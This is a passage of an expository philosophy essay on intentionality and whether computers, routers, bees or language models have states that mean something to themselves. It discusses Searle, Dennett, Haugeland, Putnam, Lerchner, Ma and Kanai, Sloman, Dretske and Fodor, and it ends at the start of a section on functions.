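# Which information-processing systems have states that mean something to the system itself

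## What does it mean for a system's states to mean something to the system?

Intentionality is the philosophical term for aboutness. A belief can be about icebergs and a film can be about Paris, but icebergs and Paris are not about anything (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987, *Intentionality*). The word comes from a Latin verb for aiming or pointing, and it has no special connection with doing things on purpose. Intentions are just one kind of intentional state, as are beliefs, hopes and fears. Franz Brentano revived the medieval term in 1874 and claimed that all mental phenomena have this property and that no physical phenomenon does. Books and computers seem to be counterexamples to the second half of his claim, since they are physical and seem to be about things too. A common response is that they are about things only for the people who use them, whereas a thought is about something for the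 thinker. A system whose states are about things for the system itself can be called an "intentional engine", though the term is not standard and does not explain what makes a system one.

### Aboutness, content and error

A mental state can be about something that does not exist. People once believed in phlogiston, and anybody can want a two-ton diamond, but nobody can sit next to a person who does not exist. Aboutness also depends on how a thing is described. If Ann sits next to Jones, and Jones is the Mad Strangler, then Ann sits next to the Mad Strangler, whatever she thinks. Yet she may believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is harmless. Philosophers therefore need a notion of content, which is what a state represents and how it represents it. Ann's belief, for example, has the content that Jones is harmless.

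The physical state that carries a content is its vehicle, such as a pattern of firing neurons, a voltage, or ink on paper. A vehicle has a size and a location, while the content it carries can be true or false. *Symbol Grounding* (Thompson, 1997) separates the two by defining the symbols of classical AI as physically realized things that people can identify by their form and can interpret as having a meaning. The meaning needs explaining, because form alone does not obviously supply it.

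The usual test of whether a state has content is whether it can be wrong, as a belief about an iceberg can be and the iceberg itself cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* describes an influential version of this test from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who reasons that a device cannot represent something unless it can misrepresent it, so there must be something the device is supposed to do and can fail to do.

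Falsehood is a little too narrow a criterion for failure. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a customer who shops from a list, and a detective who could write an identical list to record what the customer buys. If the list does not match what is in the bag, the customer has bought the wrong things, whereas the detective has made an error in the record. Desires are like the customer's list, because an unsatisfied desire is not false. Beliefs and desires both have content that determines what counts as a match with the world, and therefore what counts as a mismatch.

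### Original, derived and as-if intentionality

The philosopher John Searle, who holds that real intentionality, or aboutness, belongs to minds, uses three remarks about thirst to distinguish ways of talking about it. A person who truly says "I am thirsty" has a desire to drink, and that desire is about drinking whether or not anyone else interprets it that way. This is original intentionality, which Searle calls "intrinsic". The French sentence for "I am very thirsty" is also about thirst, but only because French speakers use those sounds that way, so its intentionality is derived. When a gardener says that the lawn is thirsty, the lawn has no desire to drink, and nobody uses it as a symbol for one. The gardener is describing dry grass figuratively, and Searle calls such cases "as-if" intentionality.

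On Searle's view, derived intentionality always rests on original intentionality. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality* summarizes his position as grounding the meaning of language in the biologically more basic intentionality of the mind or brain. That is plausible for sentences, but it is less clear how to apply the distinction to a machine that does something by itself. Dennett and Haugeland offer a good test case.

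Suppose an American soft-drink machine has a device that accepts quarters. When a quarter drops in, the device enters a physical state, Q, which we might read as "genuine US quarter here now". Sometimes a worthless slug also puts it into Q, and the owner calls that a mistake. Someone then ships the machine to Panama. Standard vending machines cannot distinguish the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from US quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The device enters Q exactly as before, but now the balboa is the right coin and accepting a US quarter is a mistake.

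Nothing inside the machine has changed, but different occurrences of Q now count as errors. So whatever makes an occurrence of Q correct or mistaken must lie outside the machine, with the people who design, own and use it. This is a very clear case of derived intentionality. Believers in original intentionality add that a person's beliefs do not depend on an owner in this way. Dennett tells the story to deny that people and the machine differ in kind in this respect.

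The example also shows that the error test is not enough by itself. The coin device passes it in a sense, since people can list its mistakes. We also have to ask who or what sets the standard for what counts as a mistake.

### Why correlation is not yet meaning

An obvious suggestion is to leave the owners out and look at what a state goes along with in the world. Claude Shannon, an American mathematician and engineer, supplied the measure for this in 1948. Suppose X is something uncertain, such as the age of a tree. Its entropy is the average uncertainty about it in bits:

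H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If every age from 1 to 64 years is equally likely, the entropy is 6 bits, because six yes-or-no questions are enough to find the age. The information that a second variable Y carries about X is the amount by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Let Y be the number of rings in the trunk. If the tree adds exactly one ring a year, the count removes all the uncertainty about the tree's age, so it carries 6 bits of information about it. If the rings are blurred, so that each count leaves two equally likely ages, it carries 5 bits. Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory, since an engineer can transmit a signal without knowing what it is about. Information in his sense is often called syntactic information.

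A tree's forty rings carried information about its age before there were any foresters, but they lack several things we expect of meaning. Shannon's measure of mutual information is symmetrical, so the age carries as much information about the rings as the rings carry about the age, yet nobody thinks a tree's age is about its rings. The rings also correlate with other things, such as the number of winters the tree has lived through, and the measure doesn't determine which of these the rings are about.

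The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a stricter relation, in which a state carries information about a property only if a law of nature connects the two. Under this condition, a compass needle indicates north but not where polar bears live, even though they live in the north, because no law puts them there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that lawful connection is still too coarse to distinguish everything a belief can. If temperature varies by law with atmospheric pressure, a column of mercury that indicates one also indicates the other, yet a person can believe something about the temperature and have no opinion about the pressure.

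Error is the harder problem, because if a state carries information about a property only when the property is guaranteed to be there, the state can never carry false information. Requiring only a high probability still leaves a difficulty. If a type of slug reliably works the vending machine, it puts the machine into Q by the same physical laws as a quarter does. Q therefore correlates best with "a quarter or one of those slugs", and on that reading the machine made no mistake in accepting the slug. Tree rings raise the same problem. In a very dry year some trees add no ring, so a forester who counts the rings will get the age wrong, but it is hard to see what error the tree has made.

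Correlation still matters, because a state that varied independently of everything in its surroundings would be a poor candidate for meaning anything about them. But correlation alone provides no standard of correctness, and most of the theories of content that philosophers have built on it are attempts to add one.

### Syntactic and semantic engines

There is also a puzzle about how content could affect what a system does. The size of a voltage determines whether it opens a gate in a circuit, regardless of what the voltage stands for. Haugeland's *Semantic engines* (1981) set out the solution that inspired classical cognitive science.

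Haugeland begins with formal systems, which are like games. Their tokens, starting position and legal moves define them completely. In peg solitaire, a player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole and removes the jumped peg. The color and price of the pegs make no difference. Haugeland describes another game, played with thirty-three dominoes and two baskets, that looks quite unlike solitaire but is formally the same game, because every position and move in one has a match in the other. On his account, a computer is an automatic formal system, meaning a physical device that makes the moves by itself. Other writers call this a syntactic engine because its behavior depends only on the form of its symbols.

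The tokens may also have an interpretation that connects them with the outside world. Haugeland says they then have a syntactic role as counters in a game and a semantic role as statements about something. Logic and arithmetic give a precise account of how the two roles fit together. If the starting tokens are all true under the interpretation, and the rules never lead from true tokens to a false one, a machine that follows the rules will produce only truths, although no part of it responds to truth or detects meanings. In Haugeland's words, "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". He calls an automatic formal system with such an interpretation a semantic engine, and credits the term to Dennett.

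How much freedom does the interpreter have? Less than one might think. Haugeland imagines a machine that prints strings such as

= 5 = 1 ÷

which is gibberish if the symbols have their usual meanings. But they might be in code. There are fifteen symbols in all, and over a trillion ways of reshuffling the ordinary meanings among them. Under one scheme the string reads 9 ÷ 9 = 8, which looks like arithmetic and is false, as are the machine's other outputs under that scheme. Under another it reads 1 + 1 = 2, and every one of the other outputs that Haugeland lists comes out true as well. A scheme like that is a rare find, and it lets the finder predict how the machine will complete an unfinished string. So it reflects something real about the machine.

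Outside mathematics, the requirement is looser, and Haugeland admits that nobody has a satisfactory account of it. The outputs have to make sense given the inputs. If a robot regularly adds a certain token when a rabbit runs past, "flaming giraffe" is probably a bad interpretation of that token.

A good interpretation of a machine's states has to fit what the machine does, and most candidates do not. But a good fit doesn't show that the states mean anything to the machine, because an observer can find one in a device that has no use for the interpretation. Nor does fit settle what the states are about, since the same sums are true of sheep and of dollars. The best-known argument that symbol manipulation is never enough for understanding is Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules for the characters.

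Dennett applied the same ideas to people. Neurons, like gates, respond to the physical properties of their inputs, so a brain can no more react to meaning as such than a computer can. But over a long period, evolution can shape brains whose physical reactions are nearly always appropriate to the meanings. In a career summary circulated as *Overview of my work in philosophy* (2010), he describes brains as syntactic engines that can mimic the competence of semantic engines. He uses "semantic engine" slightly differently from Haugeland, who would count people and intelligent computers as semantic engines if cognitive science is right. Dennett treats a true semantic engine, which would react to meaning itself, as an ideal that a brain can only approximate.

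Some critics think this refutes Dennett, since people seem to draw conclusions because of what their thoughts mean, and on his view they never quite do. He accepts this consequence. His argument at least removes one easy way of separating brains from machines, because if responding only to physical form rules out meaning in a computer, it also rules out meaning in a brain.

### Three questions that often run together

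Whether a state means something to the system can be a question about content, namely whether the state has a content and a standard of error that no outside interpreter has supplied. On the usual view, the vending machine's states do not, because what counted as an error changed when the machine's owners changed.

The question can also be whether the system itself uses or understands the state as being about something. Haugeland remarks that a book pays no attention to what "it" says, which is one reason for attributing the statements to the author. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them and revise them when the evidence went against them, and he finds it hard to see why such opinions would not be the robot's own. He treats whether the robot would also have to care, in the sense of having a stake in what it said, as a further issue. Using a state to guide action requires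 much less than understanding it as a sign, and requiring such understanding risks a regress in which an inner reader needs an inner reader of its own.

The question can also be whether the system is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would not count a solution to the problem of intentionality as a solution to this one. In ordinary life, intentionality and consciousness each seem to occur without the other. Someone in a dreamless sleep still believes that Berlin is the capital of Germany. A vague anxiety may be vividly conscious without being about anything in particular, though some philosophers argue that all such feelings represent something.

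Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness depends on content or content on consciousness. Dennett, in *Self-portrait* (1994), treats content as more fundamental and argues that a theory of consciousness has to build on it. Searle and Galen Strawson derive intentionality from consciousness, and Searle holds that a state that could never become conscious is not mental at all. If they are right, a system that isn't conscious has no original content. But that conclusion needs an argument, and anyone who uses "means something to the system" for both content and consciousness assumes it from the start.

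### Four cases

An accountant may read the number in a spreadsheet cell as a firm's debts, but the spreadsheet's formulas would calculate the same results if it stood for the number of sheep in a flock.

A packet-switching network, such as the internet, breaks messages into packets. Each router uses the address on a packet and its own table of routes to pass the packet to the next router. When a link fails, routers exchange signals and change their tables, usually without anyone looking at them.

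A honeybee that has found good flowers returns to the hive and performs a waggle dance. The angle and length of one part of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of the food. Other bees follow the dance and then search in roughly the right place.

A language model is a neural network, a large set of connected, simple numerical units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the model predicts text well. Its output reads as being about Paris or icebergs, but no engineer assigned meanings to the individual numbers inside it.

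## Does a spreadsheet compute anything apart from its users?

A firm has six loans and owes $8,000 on each. Its accountant types 6 into cell A1 of a spreadsheet and 8, for thousands of dollars, into cell B1. Cell C1 contains the formula =A1*B1 and shows 48. The accountant clearly supplies the interpretation of these numbers as loans and dollars, but it is harder to say whether the accountant also supplies the multiplication. If so, the machine contains no symbols until somebody looks at it, and we can hardly ask what its symbols mean to it.

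### From voltages to debts

The machine's memory stores each number in a row of circuits, each at either a high or a low voltage. Engineers usually call a high voltage 1 and a low one 0. In plain binary code, 6 is 0110 and 8 is 1000. (Spreadsheets mostly use a more elaborate code that can handle fractions, but the difference doesn't matter here.) To multiply the numbers, the processor copies both rows into an arithmetic circuit. The voltage at each transistor's input switches it on or off, which changes the voltage at the input of the next, until another row of circuits settles into 110000, which is binary for 48. The program then looks up the shapes of the characters "4" and "8", and the screen lights the right pixels.

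The voltages, the switching and the light from the screen are physical. Saying that the machine handles ones and zeros, or multiplies six by eight, describes them computationally. The claim that the firm owes $48,000 comes only from the accountant's interpretation.

A router has the same three layers. Suppose a packet arrives with the address 10110110, and the router's table lists port 1 for addresses that start with 10 and port 3 for addresses that start with 1011. Both entries match, and routers normally use the longer one, so the packet leaves through port 3. Physically, voltages have triggered the transmitter at one port and not at another. Computationally, the router has found the longest matching prefix. A network engineer may add that the packet is on its way to the Chicago office. The 48 on the accountant's screen has no further effect unless somebody reads it, but the router's lookup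 sends the packet down a particular wire even if nobody reads the result.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) assumed that computers compute and argued that computation could never be enough for understanding. He was arguing against what he called "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that answered questions about simple stories. In Searle's example, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Readers infer that he didn't eat the hamburger, and Schank's programs could also answer questions whose answers weren't stated in the story.

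Searle imagines carrying out the program's steps himself, on text in a language he can't read. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside give him a second batch and then a third, with English rules for matching characters by shape and handing certain ones back. Without his knowing, they call the batches a script, a story, and questions about the story, and they call the characters he hands back answers. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also gets stories and questions in English, and answers those equally well because he understands them. In Chinese he has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, and he still doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

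Researchers at Berkeley gave Searle what he calls the systems reply. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of characters, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and the characters, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Some defenders insist that he now contains a subsystem that does. Searle replies that this subsystem doesn't know the story is about hamburgers, because it only connects one squiggle with another. He thinks the only reason to believe it understands is that it produces the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is what the dispute is about.

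When the man in Searle's Chinese room has memorized the rules and says he understands nothing, he is reporting only on himself, whereas the systems reply is about the whole system. If we asked him in English what happened in the story, he would say he had no idea, but if we asked him in Chinese, he would answer correctly. Searle needs a reason for letting the English answer settle what everything in the man's head understands. His thought experiment shows that someone can follow the rules without learning from them what the characters mean, but it doesn't rule out that something else about a system could supply the meaning.

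In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), Aaron Sloman complains that Searle refutes only the extreme thesis that anything running a suitable program will understand. If a machine needs a person to carry out millions of its steps, that person's tiredness, boredom or mistakes can ruin its performance. Sloman therefore agrees with Searle that a mind needs machinery with the right causal powers, but he sees no reason why a computer couldn't have them.

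### Who puts in the zeros and ones?

In his Chinese room argument, Searle assumed that a computer at least manipulates symbols. About ten years later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he denied even this, on the ground that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". He compares computers with carburetors. We define a carburetor by its physical effects, so nobody claims to be able to make one out of pigeons. But people do claim that a computer could consist of pigeons, water pipes, or cats and cheese, because anything counts as a computer if somebody can assign zeros and ones to its states. By that standard, Searle says, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it has the same structure as the program.

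Searle accepts that a stricter definition of computation, such as one requiring the program's states to cause one another, could probably exclude the wall. But he thinks a deeper problem would remain. We might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but they could not function as chairs until somebody used them or regarded them as chairs. Similarly, we might find a pattern in the brain that matches a program, but he thinks it would not be a computation until somebody treated it as one.

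Searle argues that the machine's own parts cannot do the interpreting. Dennett had suggested that we can break an intelligent task down into simpler and simpler ones until no intelligence is left to explain. Searle applies this to six times eight. One part of the machine multiplies, but only by adding six to itself seven times. The parts below it add, but only by converting the numbers to binary, and the parts at the bottom just write and erase zeros and ones. Searle objects that these zeros and ones need an interpreter as much as the multiplication did. This is no problem for a store-bought computer, because the user is the interpreter. He thinks it is fatal to the claim that the brain is a computer.

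Searle admits it is awkward for his view that we explain what computers do by referring to their programs, as when we say that a key had a certain effect because the machine was running one text editor and not another. He answers that such explanations refer indirectly to the programmers' intentions. That explains how the program got there, but not why it is so useful for predicting what the machine will do next. The spreadsheet is more like a pump than a chair in this respect, because if the accountant changes A1 to 7, C1 will change to 56 whatever the accountant thinks the cells are doing.

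### A rock that runs a program

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the problem of the wall a more exact form in 1988. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) summarize his conclusion as follows: every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, given a suitable mapping. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. A simple one has a button and two states, off and on. Pressing the button switches the state, and otherwise the state stays the same.

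If the system is instead a rock in a garden, we can count a peck from a bird as a press of the button. The rock is warming in the sun, so its molecules are never in quite the same arrangement twice. We can call the arrangements at four successive minutes r1, r2, r3 and r4.

| Time | Arrangement of the rock | State under the mapping | What happens in the next minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | r1 | off | The bird pecks |
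| 12:01 | r2 | on | No peck |
| 12:02 | r3 | on | The bird pecks |
| 12:03 | r4 | off | |

Every change in the table follows the machine's rules, so the rock has apparently run the program. But the table was made by working out what the machine would do and then assigning the machine's states to whatever states the rock passed through. The same method works for a machine with a thousand states, as long as the rock never repeats a state.

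David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a real implementation must also get the transitions that did not occur right. If the bird had not pecked just after 12:00, the machine should have stayed off, as a real push-button circuit would have. But a peck barely affects a rock, so the rock would still have reached much the same arrangement by 12:01, which the mapping counts as on. Like the circuit, the spreadsheet passes this test, since C1 would have shown 56 if A1 had been 7, even if nobody ever types a 7.

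A detailed enough mapping could still make the rock count as implementing the machine, because a peck disturbs a few molecules. The mapping could count "r2 after a peck" as on and "r2 without a peck" as off, and do the same for every series of pecks that might have happened. But somebody would first have to work out what the machine does, then compile the mapping case by case. Excluding the rock therefore requires a limit on the mappings as well as a test of what would have happened with different pecks. A natural limit is that each part of the machine must correspond to its own part of the device, and that these parts must affect one another as the rules describe.

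### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind argues that no limit on the mappings can make computation independent of observers. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, wants to show that running a program can't produce consciousness, but most of his argument is about what computation is. It starts from the standard picture of implementation. The laws of physics take a device from state p to state p′, the rules of a computation lead from abstract state A to A′, and a mapping f connects the two:

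f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′

We can run the device and then interpret the result, or interpret the starting state and then apply the rules. Both should give the same answer. In the spreadsheet, the starting state p is the pattern of voltages for 6 and 8, its interpretation A is the problem 6 × 8, and applying the rules of multiplication to A gives A′, which is 48.

Lerchner thinks the abstract states are concepts, and that only a creature with experiences can have concepts. To form the concept of red, an agent must see many red things and extract what they have in common. A clustering algorithm can group pictures by color and calculate the center of each group. But he argues that without any experience of red, the algorithm has only found a dense region in a space of numbers. The mapping f connects voltages with concepts, so it has to be in an experiencing agent, whom he calls the mapmaker, and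 not in the machine.

Lerchner accepts that a chip sorts voltages into high and low by itself, which he calls discretization. A transistor can settle at 5 volts and stay there despite small disturbances. In his view, physics can't assign those stable states to a finite set of symbols such as 0 and 1, which he calls alphabetization. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation. This, he says, is because the mapmaker has decided to treat both voltages as the same symbol. A series of stable voltages also doesn't determine what is being computed. Depending on the key used to interpret it, the same series can be a melody, that melody backward, or a stream of stock prices.

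According to Lerchner, physics gives rise to consciousness, conscious agents form concepts, and only then can they turn a physical process into a computation. Functionalists, who hold that a state is mental because of its causal role, not its material, often put computation before consciousness. They suppose that physics gives rise to computation and that the right computation gives rise to consciousness. On his account, a program can't produce the agent that makes it count as a program. He allows that an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical constitution, and he also draws moral conclusions about AI from the argument.

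Lerchner is too quick to treat A as a concept. The off state of the push-button machine is only a position in a set of rules, not a concept of anything, and a device can follow the rules even if nobody has thought of them. A mapping can also exist without anyone thinking of it, just as Everest had a height in meters before anyone invented the meter. Engineers decide how to build the chip, but once it exists, the next transistor responds to 2.0 and 2.1 volts in the same way. Lerchner may use "symbol" to mean something that already has a meaning. If so, he is right that switching alone doesn't produce symbols, but this only repeats the conclusion of the Chinese room, and the switching still doesn't depend on observers.

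### What survives a change of labels

Ma and Kanai, who are also interested in consciousness, develop this kind of reply in detail. They propose two conditions that a computational property must meet to be relevant to consciousness, but they don't claim that meeting both is enough to make anything conscious.

Their criterion C1 requires the property to belong to the system and not to somebody's description of it. To test this, we rename the system's variables in any way that preserves its behavior and check whether the property remains. For example, a triangle's angles stay the same if we swap the names of the x-axis and the y-axis, but which side of a coin counts as heads depends on how we label the coin.

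Criterion C2 concerns interventions, in which we set a variable to some value and let the system carry on by itself. Ma and Kanai require the system to have several variables that constrain one another, and to respond to interventions in a way that is characteristic of its mechanism. A bimetallic strip satisfies C1 because it bends when the temperature changes, whatever we call it. It also responds reliably when we heat it, but it fails C2 because a simple description of it has only one variable.

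Their main example of a system that meets both conditions is a Hopfield network, a set of connected nodes that settles into stored patterns. A very small one has three nodes, a, b and c, each of which can be +1 or −1. The connection between a and b has weight +1, and c's connections to a and b have weight −1. To update a node, we multiply each other node's value by the weight of its connection to the node being updated, then add the results. The node takes the sign of the total, or stays as it is if the total is zero.

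The pattern (+1, +1, −1) is stable under this rule. If we flip a to −1, the total for a is (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) = 2, so it goes back to +1. The totals for b and c are zero, so they stay the same, and the network has corrected the error. If we flip both a and b, their totals are zero and the total for c is 2, so the network settles into the mirror image, (−1, −1, +1). Renaming the nodes doesn't change which patterns are stable or which errors the network can correct.

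Suppose we write down the final pattern for each of the eight possible starting patterns and build a device that looks up the answer. It gives the same outputs as the network, but if we change a value after the device has fetched its answer, nothing corrects the change. Ma and Kanai conclude that the lookup table fails C2. They are right about a table of final answers, but a table of single steps is a harder case, because a device that consulted it repeatedly would also correct a flipped node. That device would still differ from the network if we intervened on the mechanism, since changing one weight in the network affects many transitions, while changing one table entry affects only one. Whether a lookup table meets C2 therefore depends partly on which interventions we allow.

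Ma and Kanai distinguish three tiers of work in identifying a computation. Tier (i) is choosing labels, such as "melody" or "stock prices", and they grant Lerchner that these choices are arbitrary. Tier (ii) is choosing the boundary of the system, the variables and the possible interventions. Scientists have to make these choices too, but can make them badly. If we described the spreadsheet by the temperature of each chip, we couldn't predict what C1 will show, whereas changing a label doesn't affect what we can predict.

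Tier (iii) is finding the right level of detail, and here Ma and Kanai think that the system's dynamics can decide. One measure they mention is Erik Hoel's effective information. Suppose that a memory circuit has four voltage levels. From any of the three lowest, it is equally likely to go next to any of those three, and from the highest it always stays where it is. We set the circuit to each level equally often and measure, in bits, how much the next level reveals about the level we set. Then we treat the three lowest levels as a single state called "low", and set the circuit to low and high equally often:

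Four levels: 2 − ¾ log₂ 3 ≈ 0.81 bits

Two levels: 1 − 0 = 1 bit

The two-level description does better on this measure because the differences it ignores have no lasting effects. This is an answer to Lerchner's point about small changes in voltage. The circuit's behavior, not the mapmaker, gives us a reason to group the low voltages together.

In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) defend Lerchner against accounts of this kind, objecting that physical facts alone don't settle how to divide a system into states or where to draw its boundary. Ma and Kanai largely concede that the result at tier (iii) depends on the choices at tier (ii), and that different measures may favor different levels of detail. But it doesn't follow that observers create what they find after making those choices. For example, a doctor has to decide where the heart ends and the arteries begin, but that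 decision doesn't make the heart pump blood.

The formula cell does badly on C2. A1 affects C1, but C1 doesn't affect A1, so the cells don't constrain each other, although the memory circuits underneath them may. The network of routers does better because routers change one another's tables. Failing C2 doesn't show that the spreadsheet computes nothing, since a calculation can run in one direction. Ma and Kanai designed C2 to find candidates for consciousness, and they doubt that standard chatbots meet it from one session to the next.

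### One computation, many meanings

So something in the spreadsheet is independent of its users. But it may not be multiplication, or even addition. Consider a circuit that adds numbers of three binary digits and drops any carry beyond the third. It turns 010 and 011 into 101, which means that 2 + 3 = 5. Now let a high voltage count as 0 and a low one as 1. The same voltages now read 101 and 100 for the inputs and 010 for the output, or 5 + 4 = 2. That looks like a mistake, but it follows a rule. Swapping the labels turns every number n into 7 − n, so if the inputs are now x and y, the output is

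7 − [(7 − x) + (7 − y)] = x + y − 7

Because the circuit drops multiples of 8, this is the same as x + y + 1. The same circuit therefore computes x + y under one labeling and x + y + 1 under the other. Its transistors and its responses to interventions are the same in both cases. By the standard of C1, the pattern of switching that both descriptions share belongs to the system itself, but neither arithmetical function does.

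If we call the usual labeling correct because it makes the right numerals appear on the screen, we are relying on the screen and on the people who read it. In *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, William Rapaport (2015) asks whether we can describe an algorithm completely in terms internal to the machine, or whether it must have a purpose in the outside world. The adding circuit suggests that we can describe the switching without mentioning a purpose, but that we have to look beyond the circuit to say it is there to add.

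The switching also doesn't determine whether the 48 stands for thousands of dollars or for sheep, since no intervention inside the machine could reveal the difference. Ma and Kanai leave open whether relations to the environment help determine which computation a system performs. On most theories of content, what a state means depends on such relations or on the system's history. Observer-independent computation may be necessary for a machine to have meanings of its own, but it isn't sufficient.

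### What machine code refers to

Sloman thinks we should ask how a computer refers to its own memory before asking how it could refer to debts. On his basic, causal definition, a symbol S refers to an object O for a machine U if S makes U's activities involve O. When the spreadsheet calculates its formula, the program turns "A1" into a memory address, which makes the processor fetch what is stored there. Similarly, an instruction denotes an action for the machine because it makes the machine perform that action. Programs also contain conditions, which make the machine do something only if, say, two stored numbers are equal. A filing cabinet also contains information, but it does nothing of this kind with it. Sloman concludes that even a simple computer attaches primitive meanings to its symbols, regardless of how people interpret them.

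These meanings depend on use. *Approaches to Relocation*, a teaching page about moving programs in memory, describes a machine in which the number 4 is also the code for "subtract". Nothing about a stored 4 shows whether it is a number or an instruction. It works as an instruction only when the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, points to it. Sloman can accept this, since he says a symbol's role depends on how the machine uses it, not on its form.

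A harder case on the same page is a program that begins at address 0 and contains an instruction to add the number at address 12. If we move the program up by 100 places without changing the instruction, the machine will still add whatever is at address 12, although the number the programmer wanted is now at 112. The programmer will call this an error, but on Sloman's definition, "12" refers to the place it makes the machine use, and the machine used that place. As long as the hardware works, an address can't refer to the wrong thing, so the simplest kind of internal reference lacks the possibility of error that we expect of anything with content.

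Sloman also acknowledges that the machine's symbols for true and false can be swapped if we also swap "and" with "or", just as the voltage labels could be in the adding circuit. He thinks a machine would begin to distinguish truth from falsehood if it checked its stored statements and rejected those that failed, and would do so more fully if it had desires it could satisfy only by acting on true information. The computers he was writing about had no desires, so nothing they stored mattered to them. He doesn't conclude that they understood nothing, because he thinks understanding is a cluster of abilities and that it is pointless to ask which of them "real" understanding requires.

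Objects outside the machine are harder to refer to, because a symbol can't make the processor fetch the Tower of London. Sloman suggests that a system's rules of inference and its use of sensors and actions can narrow down what its symbols could refer to, though never to a single possibility. To refer to the actual Tower rather than something like it, the system also needs some causal connection to it, possibly through other speakers.

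The router falls between these cases. The "3" in its table refers to its own port in Sloman's sense, because it makes the router use that port. The entry is also supposed to concern a network in Chicago, and it can be wrong about that. If a technician plugs the cable into the wrong socket, packets for Chicago may end up in Denver. The routers may then change the entry by themselves. But so far the only reason to call the Denver delivery a mistake is that people wanted their packets to go to Chicago.

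## What could fix the content of a state without an interpreter?

Since the 1970s, many philosophers have looked for a standard of correctness that doesn't come from people outside the system. They try to give naturalistic theories, which here means theories that explain at least the simplest kinds of content without mentioning anyone's thoughts, purposes or interpretations. Mentioning these would make the explanation circular, because they already have content.

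The favorite test case is a frog, which shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In a pond this is usually a fly, but in a laboratory it may be an inedible pellet. Either way, the same cells in the frog's visual system fire first, and we can call this firing the snap signal. Most people would say that the frog has mistaken the pellet for a fly, or at least for food. But what makes this a mistake, when nobody has given the snap signal a meaning?

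### Causes that should not count

The simplest answer is that a state represents whatever causes it. Flies cause the snap signal, so it means "fly". But pellets cause it too, so by the same rule it means "fly or pellet", and the frog that snaps at a pellet is right. Every possible error becomes part of the content as soon as it happens. This is the disjunction problem, which the American philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous. (A disjunction is a statement of the form "A or B".)

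The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists several things that can cause a person's thought of a dog without being what the thought is about. A fox in poor light can cause it, and so can a drug or an electrode. So can the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", though someone who thinks of dogs on hearing it has made no mistake. Even a real dog causes the thought only through an image on the retina, so a causal theory has to explain why the thought is about the dog and not the image.

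Dretske's 1981 informational theory requires more than causation, but information in his strict sense can never be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* repeats his example of a neighborhood where people start making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels start ringing them. The rings then stop carrying the information that someone is at the door, rather than carrying false information.

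Dretske tried to explain how a state can be mistaken by letting a period of learning fix its content. Suppose a teacher trains a pupil to go into a certain mental state only when there is a dog. On his account, the state means "dog" after the training, so the pupil makes a mistake if a fox triggers it. Fodor objected that a fox would have triggered it on the last day of training too, if one had appeared, so we could just as well say that the pupil learned to recognize dogs or foxes. If we answer that the teacher had dogs in mind, we make the content depend on an interpreter.

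### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution ranks the causes. Let X be a type of brain state. On his theory, X means "dog" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that dogs cause X.
2. Anything else that causes X does so only because dogs cause X, and the reverse is not true.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of how the links arose.

If dogs stopped causing X, foxes would stop too, because a fox causes X only when someone takes it for a dog. But if foxes stopped causing X, perhaps because the person got better glasses, dogs would still cause it. So X means "dog", and X is an error when a fox causes it. The same test deals with the question about Fido, which brings dogs to mind only because X is already connected with dogs. The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's, where a bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but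 saliva does not mean "food".

An electrode is a harder case, since it can make the neurons fire whether or not dogs do. The way dogs look also poses a problem. If dogs caused X only through one look, they would stop causing X if that look stopped causing it. But if dogs came to look different, the old look would still cause X, so by Fodor's test X would mean the look and not the dog. In reality, many doglike looks and sounds cause X. Any of them could stop causing X without affecting the others, and there may be no basic link on which all the rest depend.

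The theory also requires that the thinker can, at least in principle, tell the causes apart. Before chemists could distinguish jadeite from nephrite, people called both jade. Neither mineral could stop causing the thought of jade unless the other did too, so each causal link depended on the other. The frog is in the same position when a pellet resembles a fly closely enough.

It is also unclear why the dependence should exist. Brain cells fire for chemical and electrical reasons, which don't explain why foxes could make them fire only because dogs can. The natural explanation is that the cells mean "dog" and people sometimes mistake foxes for dogs. If that is right, the dependence results from meaning and cannot be its source. Fodor may have found a good test for what a state means in a creature that already has thoughts, but his theory was meant to explain how a creature could have thoughts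 in the first place.

### Functions, and a bacterium in the wrong hemisphere

People can use a column of mercury to measure either temperature or air pressure, and which one it measures depends on its function. A thermometer gets its function from the people who make and use it, so it doesn't show how content could be fixed without an interpreter. But hearts have functions even though nobody made them for a purpose.

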